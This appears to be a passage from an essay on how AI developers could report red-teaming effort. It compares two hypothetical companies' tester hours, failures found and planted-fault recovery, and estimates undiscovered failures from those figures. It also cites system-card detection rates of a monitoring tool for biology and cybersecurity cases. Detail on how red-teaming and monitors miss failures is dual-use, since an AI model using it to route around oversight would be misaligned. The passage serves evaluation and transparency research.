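| Conversations | 12,000 | 4,000 |
| Skills | 5 security specialists | 25 specialists in security or biology |
| Languages | 2 | 6 |
| Version | 700 hours on the launch version, the rest on an earlier one | All on the launch version |
| Access | Chat only | Chat and agent tools, with safeguards on and off |
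| Distinct failures found | 40 | 30 |
| Failures seen only once | 18 | 6 |
| Testing time before the first serious failure | 90 hours | 30 hours |
| Planted faults found | 8 of 20 | 17 of 20 |
| Fixes retested on the launch version | 10 of 40 | 28 of 30 |

Company A announced 25 times as many testers as Company B, but they spent less than half as much time on the launch version. Company A's testers found more failures, which could mean that its model has more. Company B's testers found a serious failure sooner, but that alone doesn't show that its model is less safe, because better testers would also find one sooner.

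The planted faults, as in an auditing game, help to separate the two explanations. Company A's testers found 40 per cent of them. If they also found 40 per cent of the real failures, their 40 finds would imply a total of about 100, with about 60 still undiscovered. Company B's testers found 85 per cent of the planted faults, so on the same assumption their 30 finds would imply a total of about 35, with about five undiscovered.

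With only 20 planted faults, these estimates are rough. The 95 per cent range for the total is about 63 to 209 for Company A and 31 to 48 for Company B. Even so, Company A clearly has more reason to keep looking.

Counting the failures seen only once would not have revealed this. The estimated missing mass is 0.15 per cent for both companies (18 in 12,000 and 6 in 4,000). This estimate covers only what the same testers would find if they continued in the same way, so it leaves out failures that depend on a language they don't speak or a tool they never had.

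OpenAI's GPT-5.6 system card reports some of these measures: the access outside red-teamers had, roughly how long AISI's jailbreaks took, and how well one automated jailbreak worked before and after OpenAI's fixes. It doesn't give the number of outside testers, their total hours, the languages they used, the number of distinct failures, or how many of those failures they saw only once.

It also does not report a test with planted faults, though OpenAI runs a similar test on its monitoring software. On a set of prepared examples, the software flagged 94.8 per cent of the high-risk biology cases and 80.6 per cent of the cybersecurity ones. A comparable figure for human testers would be useful.

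Anthropic's system card for Fable 5 gives better information about testing effort and about which model each outside group attacked. Anthropic's paper on its first classifier bounty is the best example of counting active participants and their hours, but it isn't a system card.

Companies could manipulate these measures too, by padding the hours, counting one failure as several, or planting faults that are easy to find. An outsider should therefore choose the planted faults and check a sample of the logs. Making all the figures look good at once is still harder than recruiting another thousand volunteers.

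Most of these figures would not help anyone attack a model, so security is a weak reason to withhold them. Feffer and colleagues make the same point about the cost of red teaming. They also want reports to name the important risks that testers knowingly left out. For many models, those would include harm over weeks of use and large groups of agents working together. A list of untested weaknesses could help an attacker choose a target, so a developer might reasonably give the most sensitive entries only to regulators.
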